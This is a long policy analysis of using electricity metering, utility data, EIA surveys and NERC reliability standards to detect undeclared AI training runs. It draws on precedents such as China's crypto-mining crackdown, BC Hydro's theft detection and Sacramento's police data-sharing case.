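A more careful developer would put its chips on a larger electricity user's premises, so that the utility's meter recorded only the combined load. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice a site that used less than a fifth of its host's power. A 26 kW site would therefore need a host that averages at least 128 kW, and the United States has about 235,000 of those. The count leaves out data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which would have to declare their computing anyway. Inspectors could also install meters inside those buildings. Billing data wouldn't show which of the remaining hosts had AI chips, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample.

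They wouldn't have to find every site. All the sites work on the same model, so one discovery would show that an illegal run was under way and could provide evidence about the others. Suppose a 10^26 FLOP run uses 131 of the 235,000 hosts. A random visit then finds a site with probability 131 ÷ 235,000, or about 1 in 1,800. The chance that *k* visits all miss is roughly e^(−131*k* ÷ 235,000). For a 95% chance of at least one find, inspectors need to bring this down to 5%, or 1 in 20. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, this takes

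visits = 3 × 235,000 ÷ 131 ≈ 5,400

Parshall's slightly more exact method gives 2,649 visits a year for two years. Two years is roughly the longest run worth starting under a strict international regime. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes about 30,000 workplace inspections a year.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. If Rahman's figure of 4,706 sites is right, about 150 visits over the two years would be enough. Hurrying wouldn't help the developer much, because finishing in a quarter of the time would take at least four times as many sites, and inspectors making the same number of visits per year would still have about the same chance of finding one.

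The following table gives Parshall's counts for a 95% chance of finding a site within two years. In the basic case, inspectors know they are looking for 16-chip sites and never overlook one.

| Size of run (FLOP) | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year, basic case | If inspectors don't know the size of the sites | If half of visits to a host miss the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 | 48,224 |
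| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 | 534 |

The basic case also makes the optimistic assumption that billing data would expose every site that used more than a fifth of its host's power. When Parshall tried a very simple screen on real meter data, looking for a lasting rise of 20% in monthly use, it missed 17% to 26% of such sites. Better screens may miss fewer, but this one raises the number of random visits needed by a factor of 1.9. If inspectors also overlooked the chips half the time, catching a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 10,000 visits a year, still only a third as many as OSHA makes. Catching a 10^25 FLOP run would take more than 90,000.

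The draft treaty sets a still lower limit, 10^24 FLOP. A run just over it needs only two sites, and by the same formula inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year even in the basic case. Searching grid data and inspecting at random could plausibly help enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but probably not a ban at 10^24. At that level, an overseer would have to rely mainly on tracking chips and on whistleblowers.

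Using more sites also increases the number of people who could reveal a run. A run with 131 sites has up to 131 hosts, and the hosts' staff, electricians and internet providers might notice the extra equipment. Parshall estimates that each site would need about one hands-on repair a year, which together would keep one or two technicians fully occupied. Rahman suggests paying whistleblowers as the Securities and Exchange Commission does, which gives them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

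Whether a 95% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a developer depends on what it expects to gain. In Parshall's simple model of deterrence, a developer goes ahead only if the gain from success is more than 19 times the penalty for failure. An ordinary company would presumably give up, but a group that expected a frontier model to bring it enormous wealth or power might not.

More efficient chips will make the search harder. Two liquid-cooled servers with Nvidia's GB200 chips provide about as much computing as 16 H100s and draw around 15 kW with cooling, a load that more buildings could hide. Parshall does not cover sites that generate their own electricity, as xAI does with gas turbines at some of its data centers.

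The most serious limitation is that the method depends on honest records. A government looking for a private developer on its own territory may reasonably assume that the records are honest. But Scher and colleagues want an agreement between governments that don't trust each other, and a government with a secret project might be able to alter its utilities' data or steer inspectors away from certain hosts. So their draft lets the United States and China each use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

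### China's search for cryptocurrency mines

No government is on record as having searched its grid for AI training, but several have searched for cryptocurrency mines, which also run chips around the clock. Parshall collected the main cases, and China's 2021 ban is probably the most informative.

On June 18, 2021, the province of Sichuan told local governments to work with State Grid, the state-owned grid company, to shut down within two days 26 cryptocurrency mining projects that the company's Sichuan branch had identified. In September, the National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's planning agency, published a nationwide order telling officials to search electricity data for abnormal use and inspect large data centers in person. The order also prohibited small hydropower plants from supplying mines over private lines and added a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour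 to the mines' electricity.

The telecommunications regulator in Jiangsu province also looked for internet traffic to mining pools, the services through which miners combine their computing. It found 4,502 addresses sending such traffic. Together they used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kW per address, which is less than a tenth of what a 16-chip AI site would draw. An overseer of AI probably couldn't use this method, because a secret training run can be done without contacting a well-known service. Rahman also expects traffic monitoring to be nearly useless because operators can encrypt, reroute and reshape what they send.

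Researchers at Cambridge University's business school use data from mining pools to estimate each country's share of Bitcoin mining. They estimated that China had almost none in August 2021 and 22.3% of the world total in September. It seems very unlikely that miners built that much capacity in a month, so many of them had probably kept mining and hidden their location. The researchers also saw the figure as a sign of "significant underground mining activity." The figure is now more than five years old, so it is poor evidence of how much mining takes place in China today.

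China could evidently close large, known mines within days but had much more trouble with hidden ones. A similar result might be enough to enforce limits on AI computing. Each mine earns money independently, so closing four out of five still leaves a fifth of the industry in business. A distributed training run is more fragile, because finding even a few of its sites reveals that it exists. Runs that use some newer training methods can continue after losing sites, so Rahman advises inspectors to search the whole suspected network at once.

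### Stolen power in British Columbia

Small hidden loads were also common in British Columbia, where indoor cannabis growers stole electricity from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. The utility estimated the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours in 2006 and later at 850 gigawatt-hours a year, about 1.6% of its sales. Using police records of the lights in seized growing operations, Parshall calculates that 3,000 to 4,800 sites were stealing power at the peak, each with 20 to 32 kW of lighting, close to the load of a 16-chip AI site. BC Hydro found only about 430 to 590 thefts a year between 2006 and 2010.

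The province then required BC Hydro to build a system that could estimate how much power unknown loads were using and roughly where they were. The utility gave its customers smart meters and, by the end of 2015, was also collecting readings from 9,116 points on its distribution lines. Analysts could compare the power entering a feeder with the total on customers' meters and find sections where too much was going missing. Investigators then searched those sections for the connection.

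BC Hydro credits its smart-meter program with cutting theft by more than 80%, although an opposition politician disputed its figures at the time. Comparing feeders with customer meters can't explain most of this drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro only began adding the feeder data in October 2014. Smart meters and simpler analysis presumably caused most of the early decline.

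The comparison also finds only power that nobody has paid for. If an AI site's operator pays for its electricity, directly or through a host, the same energy appears in the feeder reading and on a customer's meter, so there is no difference to detect. BC Hydro's success therefore shows that a utility can find large numbers of loads this small when the power is stolen. To find customers who pay, a utility has to look at their pattern of use, as one in California did.

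### Customer data and the police in Sacramento

For more than a decade, the publicly owned Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) helped police look for cannabis growers among its customers. Several times a year, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, police asked the utility to search the records of all 650,000 customers for high monthly use and suspicious hourly patterns. SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips. According to court filings cited by Parshall, the threshold for high use was 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and 2,800 by 2023. The lower threshold equals an average draw of 3.8 kW, about a seventh of what a 16-chip AI site would use.

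High electricity use turned out to be weak evidence of a crime. Reason magazine reported that police who followed up on it often found fish tanks, medical devices or people mining cryptocurrency. EFF pointed out that hourly data can also show when people sleep, shower or leave the house.

EFF's lawyers sued SMUD and the city in September 2022 on behalf of a community group and, eventually, two individuals. SMUD (2025) argued that it had to share usage data when police asked, that the data belonged to the utility, and that customers had consented to some sharing and could opt out of smart meters.

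The Sacramento County Superior Court, in its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), ruled that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. The law has an exception for ongoing investigations, and SMUD's request form included a pre-printed statement that an investigation was ongoing. The court decided that regular requests covering whole zip codes did not qualify, and ordered SMUD to stop answering them unless there was an actual investigation. But it rejected the claim that the program violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, as well as all claims against the city and its police chief.

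A search for AI sites would closely resemble the Sacramento program, since it too would cover many customers whom nobody suspected. Asking the utility to run the search and report only the suspicious accounts wouldn't clearly solve the problem, because SMUD did much the same. An overseer would probably want a new law that explicitly authorized the search. The ruling doesn't prevent California from passing one, because SMUD lost under a statute, which legislators can amend, and not under the constitution.

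An AI search could also be much less intrusive. A utility could exclude household accounts, because a 26 kW site is so unlikely to be in a home. Parshall notes that the US Constitution protects commercial customers less than residential ones against searches, and that inspectors can sometimes use administrative warrants, which don't require evidence of a particular crime. Businesses might still object, because detailed power data can show a competitor how busy a factory is.

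### What made utilities cooperate

BC Hydro was losing about 105 million Canadian dollars a year, and said its theft detection paid for itself within 12 months. Malaysia's national utility also had a financial reason to search, because it lost 5.14 billion ringgit to cryptocurrency miners between 2020 and 2025. In China, State Grid was carrying out government orders, and SMUD was responding to police requests that it said it had no right to refuse.

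Cryptocurrency miners in Chelan County, Washington, are the closest parallel to an AI developer who pays for power. Most paid for their electricity, but many ran equipment in homes without the utility's approval. The utility watched for sustained jumps in use and, by March 2018, had found 28 unauthorized operations and shut down 19. It had a commercial interest in finding them because they should have been paying a higher rate and their heavy, continuous use was wearing out equipment designed for houses.

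Neither reason would apply to an AI site that paid a commercial rate at a suitable building, because the utility would lose no revenue and an extra load of less than a fifth of the host's would seldom strain the equipment. The utility wouldn't have much reason to protect the site either. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 26 kW site brings in about $18,000 a year, and all 131 sites together bring in about $2.4 million, probably divided among many utilities. A utility has much more to gain from a large, declared data center, which may justify hundreds of millions of dollars in new construction. Utilities are therefore more likely to be indifferent to finding undeclared sites than to resist it, and a legal duty to screen accounts, with payment for the work, might be enough to overcome that indifference.

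Utilities can inspect on a large scale when it pays them to. Endesa, a Spanish power company, made about 428,000 checks for electricity fraud in 2024, some 14 times the number of inspections OSHA makes in a year, and found fraud in roughly one out of six. Inspectors looking for a 10^26 FLOP training run would find a site on about one visit in 1,800 and would have no stolen electricity to bill for, so the government would almost certainly have to fund the inspections.

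## The US government's survey of data-center electricity use

The US government has no complete list even of the data centers that operate openly, and its main figures for data-center electricity use come from a model. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) started from shipments of servers and other equipment, estimated how much electricity each device uses in a year, and added cooling. They project that US data centers will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%. The International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours that year. At least one of these projections is far too high or too low unless the US accounts for almost two-thirds of the world's data-center electricity use.

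The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, wants to replace estimates of data-center electricity use with figures from the sites themselves. In 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, but gave up after five weeks.

### The emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners

In early 2024, EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity, a range too wide to be much help in grid planning. On January 26, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) approved the agency's emergency request to require 82 mining companies to answer a monthly survey for six months.

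Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions must normally publish its plan, take comments for 60 days, and then send the form to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with another 30 days for comment. OMB can waive this process for up to 180 days in an emergency, for example if delay is reasonably likely to cause public harm. In seeking a waiver, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) argued that Bitcoin's price had risen about 50% in three months, which would attract more mining, and that a cold spell in January had strained the grid.

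The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, which runs large mines in Texas, sued on February 22 in federal court in Waco. They argued that the growth of mining was not an emergency and that EIA's estimate of half an hour per response was far too low. Judge Alan Albright temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs would probably win on the emergency question. The harms he identified included compliance costs the plaintiffs could not recover and the disclosure of proprietary information.

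The parties settled on March 1. EIA dropped the survey, promised to destroy any answers it had already received, and agreed to start again with an ordinary notice and a 60-day comment period. The government also paid $2,199.45 of the plaintiffs' costs.

EIA lost over a procedural shortcut, and the court never decided whether the agency can make large computing sites report their electricity use. A survey that goes through the normal process would probably be much harder to stop. An AI regulator would be subject to the same act unless Congress exempted it, so it could face a similar legal challenge if it rushed to build a registry of chips or training runs.

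### Pilots and a proposed national survey

On March 25, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three voluntary pilot surveys of data centers, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and asked each to report on at least one site. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes an earlier voluntary EIA pilot that approached 50 facilities and got only nine responses.

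On the day the pilots began, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to EIA to support a mandatory survey. The letter, released by Warren's office, cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets the agency demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption." EIA (2026) replied on April 9, promising to finish a second round of pilots in at least three more states by September 30. It said it then planned to develop a mandatory survey.

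On November 27, EIA proposed Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, an annual survey of data centers whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on it, or about 8.7 hours each. Comments close on January 26, 2027, 60 days after publication. Because a second comment period follows, OMB probably could not approve the form before the end of February. EIA plans to run the survey in 2027, and the first answers would cover 2026.

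The capacity limit counts only computing equipment, not cooling. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the limit applies to a dedicated building or a marked-off part of a building, and several buildings that share power and cooling also have to report. An operator therefore couldn't avoid the survey just by dividing a campus into small buildings.

EIA has not said publicly whether companies must answer the survey, and Voltgrid News observed that the agency's notice does not address the question. The April letter suggests that they will have to, and the 1974 act appears to give EIA the power to require answers. But the agency plans to run the survey as part of its statistics on commercial energy use, and its existing survey of commercial buildings has been voluntary for building owners. A mandatory form still seems more likely. The choice matters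 a good deal for the response rate because companies that ignore a mandatory EIA survey risk civil penalties of more than $10,000 a day.

The notice also has no list of questions and refers only to energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics." The pilots are the best guide to what EIA might ask. They covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, the data center's type, age and floor area, its cooling system, what EIA calls server metrics, and power usage effectiveness, which is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses. None of the topics in EIA's letter separates training from inference.

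### A second set of figures from utilities

Congress has meanwhile passed a bill that would provide another way to collect data on computing sites. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) contains a section titled "Collection of data on computational load entities." It requires EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, according to 商傳媒. The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on November 19 and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1, according to Oil and Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026). Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy* that President Trump was expected to sign it on December 3.

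The bill's main purpose is to speed up permits for energy projects and other infrastructure, and data collection is a very small part of it. Oil and Gas Watch expects the bill to accelerate data-center construction. Congress evidently sees no conflict between building data centers faster and collecting data on them.

Utilities report their sales, revenue and number of customers each year on Form EIA-861, and EIA publishes most of the answers by utility. A utility knows how much electricity it sold to a data center but may know little about the power the site generates itself. Comparing the utility's figures with the operator's answers on Form EIA-872 could reveal on-site generation or misreporting. The confidentiality rules determine whether anyone outside EIA could make that comparison for individual sites.

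### Who may see the answers

EIA would collect the new survey's answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which applies when a statistical agency promises respondents confidentiality and says it will use their answers only for statistics. The agency may then use the answers to describe groups, "without identifying the individuals or organizations that comprise such groups." The law expressly prohibits regulatory and law-enforcement uses that affect a particular respondent. An official who knowingly discloses protected answers can go to prison for up to five years. The answers are also exempt from public-records requests.

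An earlier dispute over EIA data shows why such a law was needed. In 1991, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that EIA had to give company-level energy data to the department's antitrust lawyers. Congress passed the first version of the confidentiality law in 2002. EIA still runs some surveys outside the law, and it can share companies' answers to those surveys with other federal bodies for official use, including regulation.

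An AI regulator therefore couldn't lawfully use a data center's answers to Form EIA-872 to select it for inspection, check a declared training run or support a fine, unless the company gave informed consent. The regulator might get access for research, because EIA takes part in a shared process through which outsiders can apply to use confidential federal data to develop evidence. A study of how electricity use varies with the type of data center would probably qualify, but the regulator couldn't then use the data to act against any site.

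The same restriction affects the senators who asked for the survey. In *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), Senator Warren's office presented the survey as a way to hold technology companies to their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. National totals can show whether data centers as a group are driving up demand, but not whether a particular company kept its promise.

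Congress could change this for future surveys, either by telling EIA to collect the data outside the confidentiality law or by writing an exception into it. Either change would reduce the trust EIA relies on to get honest answers. It would probably be better for the AI regulator to request the information itself. The law restricts what EIA does with its copy of the answers but doesn't make the facts in them secret, so a licensing statute could require developers and data-center owners to send the regulator the same figures.

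### The demand for separate training figures

The survey would be much more useful to an overseer if it asked how much electricity went to training. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group that supports AI regulation, has called for this, though for other reasons. *Information Is Power*, a June 2026 paper by the group's Jess Maksimov, calls on Congress to fund a mandatory EIA survey in which AI data centers report their electricity use for training and inference separately.

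Maksimov argues that grid operators who know a site's mix of training and inference can keep a suitable amount of reserve power, because training makes the site's power draw swing more sharply than inference does. She adds that researchers can use the same information to look for ways to cut waste in each kind of work. Companies now publish very little of it. She cites a 2024 review of 13 major data-center operators in which only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the business.

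The efficiency argument is the better of the two. A grid operator could learn almost nothing from a yearly total for training about swings that last a second. The operator would need fast recordings and a model of the site. Maksimov recognizes this and separately proposes that federal reliability standards require large sites to supply such data.

Even a single national figure for the electricity used in AI training would be useful for compute governance, because it would show roughly how much demand a cap on training would directly remove. Power companies and ratepayers would both want to know that before taking a position. But EIA might struggle to publish the figure, because only a few companies train frontier models. Statistical agencies usually withhold a total if one or two companies account for most of it, since a competitor could work out the individual answers.

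A figure for each site would be more informative. With H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 56 gigawatt-hours, so a site that reported 5 gigawatt-hours of training in a year could not plausibly have done one on its own. A site that reported 200 gigawatt-hours might have done one large run or many small ones. The figure would also depend on whether EIA counted the electricity used to generate trial answers in reinforcement learning as training.

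The industry's objections are also strongest here. Operators treat detailed electricity data as proprietary, as Maksimov acknowledges, and an annual figure for the electricity used in training could give a rival a fair idea of how large a company's next model will be. She suggests that EIA anonymize and combine the answers before publishing them. That would keep rivals from getting a company's figures from the published statistics, but it would not prevent leaks or hacking. Operators also worry about security, because a central file of sites, their power supplies and their backup generation would help someone plan an attack.

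The basic form would be a small burden. At EIA's hourly rate, one response costs about $830, while the smallest site covered, running at full capacity, would spend about $700,000 a year on electricity for its computers alone, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Reporting electricity use for training and inference separately would be harder. A company that owns both the building and the chips could estimate the split from its job records. But many data-center owners rent space and power to tenants who bring their own servers. These owners can measure the electricity used but may not know what the tenants are computing, so EIA would have to survey the tenants too.

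### Europe's reporting rule

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, half the proposed US threshold, to report to a European database every year. They must report energy and water use, floor area, waste heat, renewable power and data traffic. They do not have to report how much of their electricity goes to training. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

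The first reporting deadline was September 15, 2024, and a technical assessment prepared for the European Commission found that only about a third of the data centers expected to report had done so. National governments are responsible for enforcement, and participation varied greatly between countries. The Commission publishes only aggregate results and must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, much as EIA would.

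Missing survey responses are a bigger problem for enforcement than for statistics. If a third of 1,400 US sites responded, EIA would have about 470 responses and could estimate electricity use at the others from their size and type. An inspector can't rely on such estimates to check compliance, and operators with something to hide are more likely than most not to respond.

Europe gets its information about training from developers instead. The EU's AI Act requires most companies that offer general-purpose models to document the computing used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Records about individual models are more useful for applying a compute threshold than records about buildings. But their accuracy depends on the developer's honesty, and the data-center database is little help in checking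 them because it has no training figures.

### How much of AI training a 1 MW survey would cover

The proposed US limit is low enough to cover any single site that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. At the rated power of an Nvidia server, 1 MW of computing equipment is about 780 H100s, which would take around five years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. To finish in 90 days with every site below the limit, a developer would need at least 21 sites, and considerably more because training across many locations is less efficient. The survey would miss the much smaller hidden sites that Parshall studied.

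Inspectors could visit every site on a list of 1,400 each year by making about a twentieth as many visits as OSHA makes to workplaces. The confidentiality law would keep EIA's list from an AI regulator, but the survey would still show how many sites a complete list should include. The regulator could build its own list from building permits, commercial directories, the disclosures that Texas requires of large users, and the new federal registration of sites above 50 MW.

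Inspectors would still have to find out what each site was running, and even if they could read the survey answers, they would get them late. A 90-day run that began in January 2027 would end in April, but the electricity it used would first appear in answers collected in 2028, combined with the site's other use for the year.

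## Mandatory reliability rules for large computing sites

EIA may not let a regulator use its survey answers against a particular data center. The reliability rules now before FERC have a different legal basis and would require the owner of a computing site of 50 MW or more to register with NERC, describe the site's equipment and follow grid operators' instructions. NERC wrote the rules largely because data centers in Virginia have repeatedly disconnected from the grid all at once.

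### How data centers can destabilize a grid

A Reuters investigation (2025) found that a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line near Fairfax, Virginia, on the evening of July 10, 2024. The line's controls switched it back on several times in case the fault had cleared, and each attempt made the voltage dip again. NERC's *Incident Review* lists six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 60 data centers switched to batteries and backup generators, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. The grid lost 1,500 MW of demand, although the utility had not disconnected anyone.

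Many data centers count voltage dips to protect their equipment. They typically switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

A sudden loss of demand raises both frequency and voltage. Power plants briefly produce more than customers use, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency climbs above 60 cycles a second. Voltage rises because the lines carry less power but still have capacitor banks switched on, which utilities use to hold voltage up under heavy load. If frequency or voltage rises too high, protective equipment can disconnect power plants or more customers, spreading the disturbance.

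In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 cycles a second and the voltage at 7% above normal. NERC judged that neither threatened reliability, though operators had to switch off capacitor banks to bring the voltage down. A similar loss followed in February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

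The largest loss so far came on July 22, 2026. Part of a cable pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because of badly tightened bolts, according to Dominion engineers and Wharton (2026) in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused data centers drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, which is nearly 4% of the demand on its system and slightly less than the sum of Dominion's preliminary figures. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes. The second loss is more worrying because it shows one group of data centers causing another to disconnect. PJM reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, complained that the sites were "disconnecting too early."

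Synchronized training can disturb a grid even when no line has a fault. Generators speed up and slow down slightly as the site's demand falls and rises with each training cycle. Large grids have natural frequencies, mostly between 0.1 and 2 cycles a second, at which groups of generators tend to swing against one another. If the training cycles repeat at close to one of these frequencies, each cycle can reinforce the last. The swings may then grow and spread far from the data center, straining equipment and possibly causing power plants to disconnect. If a 500 MW site's demand fell by 30% in every cycle, as in the detection study by Kimpson and colleagues, it would swing by 150 MW.

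The evidence for this second danger is weaker than the evidence for the first. It comes mainly from simulations and from recordings such as Dominion's, whereas Virginia has three times lost more than 1,000 MW of data center load at once.

The Department of Energy has supported work on grid oscillations since long before AI data centers were a concern. It used money from the 2009 stimulus act to help utilities pay for synchrophasors, the fast instruments that later recorded the Dominion oscillation. Its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory develops software that finds oscillations in the readings and helps engineers trace them to a source. This work was mainly aimed at faulty power plants, but engineers can use the same methods to trace an oscillation to a data center.

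### FERC's order and NERC's proposal

NERC's standards have traditionally applied to companies that own or run power plants, transmission lines and control centers, not to their customers. Early in 2026, NERC (2026) called registering customers' facilities "unprecedented" but argued that sites drawing more than 1,000 MW could seriously affect the grid. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that an alert NERC issued in May required companies already registered with it to report on how they were handling large computing sites. The alert could not require anything of the sites themselves.

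On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file reliability standards by the end of the year for computational loads, its term for data centers, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) relies on section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which lets the commission order NERC to write a standard on a particular matter. NERC already planned to file by then, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary deadline could give. The 3,800 MW loss in Virginia six days later strengthened FERC's case.

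In April, NERC proposed to register computing sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more. In August, NERC (2026) raised the proposed limits in response to comments, to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, a voltage typical of transmission lines. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) gives the reasoning for the new limits, which would cover 86% of the roughly 79,500 MW of data centers expected in the US by the end of 2027. The 75 MW limit that Texas uses would cover 80%. Since every covered site draws at least 50 MW, the new limits would cover at most about 1,360 sites, and probably far fewer.

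The change matters more for compute governance than those percentages suggest. In 90 days, a 20 MW site could do about 0.8 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations, depending on its chips, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. NERC's original limit would have covered most single sites that could cross the threshold in that time, though largely by coincidence. The revised limit leaves out some of those sites.

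The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC still has to approve the proposal. It can send a standard back to NERC but can't rewrite it itself. Brinckman, who works for the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy, expected approval in the first quarter of 2027. Duties would probably begin in stages during or after 2027, because NERC (2026) drafted separate implementation plans for the different standards.

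### What a covered site would have to do

Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, describes the August drafts, and some details may have changed before NERC filed. The company that owns a site and the company that operates it would each have to register. They would then be subject to three standards:

- CLO-001 covers connection and planning. The owner has to cooperate with studies of the site's effect on the grid and supply models of its electrical behavior. The data must include how the site responds to disturbances, how much computing equipment it has, and that equipment's "expected use(s) or behavior(s)." The owner has to update the data at least every 13 months.
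- CLO-002 covers daily operation. The site has to send grid operators the data they specify, keep a working line of communication with them and follow their operating instructions.
- CLO-003 covers monitoring and protection. Whoever owns the main transformer has to install recorders on its grid side, which capture faults and slower disturbances. The site's owner also has to have a process for setting its protective equipment.

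None of the three standards requires a site to ride through a fault, meaning to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. This omission is strange, because sites' failure to ride through faults prompted the effort. NERC put the procedural duties first because it could finish them in 2026, and it expects to write ride-through requirements in 2027. FERC wants a plan for the later standards by March 1.

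PJM doesn't want to wait for NERC's rules, so on November 16 it asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more, starting on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would get a year. PJM (2026) believes the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had been following them. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, so its rules would affect a large part of the industry even if NERC's took longer.

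Once FERC approves a standard, NERC can enforce it under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also enforce it on its own. NERC's six regional organizations carry out most audits. Federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation, compared with a little over $10,000 a day for ignoring a mandatory EIA survey. Actual reliability fines are usually much lower than the maximum. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warned data-center companies in April that the risk of FERC enforcement was substantial and urged them to take part in drafting the rules.

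### What the industry asked for

Companies that will have to obey a NERC standard help decide what it says. Transmission owners, grid operators, generators, large electricity users and other groups vote on standards in separate segments, and approval takes a weighted two-thirds majority. NERC also invited Amazon, Google and the data-center company Equinix to a technical session of its board, and consulted their trade associations.

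Grid operators have the clearest reason to support the rules. They have to keep the system in balance when thousands of megawatts of demand suddenly disappear, and they often don't know how a data center's protective equipment will behave. The models would help utilities plan, but utilities would also have to write new connection requirements and do more studies for some of their most profitable customers. For data-center owners, the drafts mean paperwork, recorders and legal risk, and later standards may require them to change equipment designed to protect their computers from power disturbances.

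The definition of a "qualified change" to a site is in dispute and bears directly on AI oversight. An owner that makes such a change has to notify the grid company and go through new studies. In July the Uptime Institute (2026), which advises and certifies data centers, noted that NERC might define the term by the site's electrical behavior at the grid connection or by its computing equipment, including the type of computing and the installed firmware and software. It urged NERC to choose the grid connection, where the equipment has well-defined characteristics.

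This is sensible engineering, because a grid operator has little reason to care which chips are in a building if the power draw stays the same. But a compute regulator would want to know when an owner replaces H100s with newer chips that do nearly twice as much training on the same power, and a definition based on computing equipment might have required the owner to report it. The August draft leaves the definition to each region's planning coordinator, which in many places is the grid operator, and requires it to be public.

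### How much of this a compute regulator could use

The reliability rules would provide something under every heading that a compute regulator would need, but seldom quite the right thing.

| Need | What the rules would provide | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Sites of 50 MW or more and their grid connections | Smaller sites, and sites with no grid connection |
| Owner | Owner and operator of the site | Tenants who own the chips, and developers who rent them |
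| Capacity | Megawatts and the amount of computing equipment | Number and type of chips |
| Type of work | Expected uses, updated at least every 13 months | A record of what the site ran |
| Ability to stop | Operating instructions from grid operators | Authority to stop a training run, and control of backup power |

Location and ownership are the most useful details in the register. A developer that rents a whole campus from another company might not be listed, but an inspector who knew the campus's location and owner could identify the tenants. The register also excludes sites without a grid connection, which could become a bigger problem as more AI companies build their own power plants.

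The information about type of work may not distinguish AI training from other uses. NERC's definition of a computing site lists "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery" together, and an owner could presumably describe a site's expected use just as broadly. Even a candid answer would be a forecast, and a developer could complete four 90-day training runs between scheduled updates.

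The recorders could reveal more about what a site is doing. NERC's existing standards require recorders of slow disturbances to store at least 30 readings a second, and the tracker that Kimpson and colleagues designed to detect training needs only two a second. If the new standard is similar, every covered site would have an instrument fast enough to show a training cycle. But the instrument would belong to the transformer's owner, which may be the data-center company itself, and its purpose would be to help engineers reconstruct disturbances. An AI regulator would need its own right to the recordings and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

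The power to stop a site is weaker still. A grid operator could order a data center to draw less power in an emergency, and the site would have to obey. But the Virginia events show that data centers can keep computing on backup systems after they leave the grid, and in 2024 many relied on those systems for hours. An order to stop a training run would have to cover the computers as well as the grid connection.

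### Smooth power and visible training

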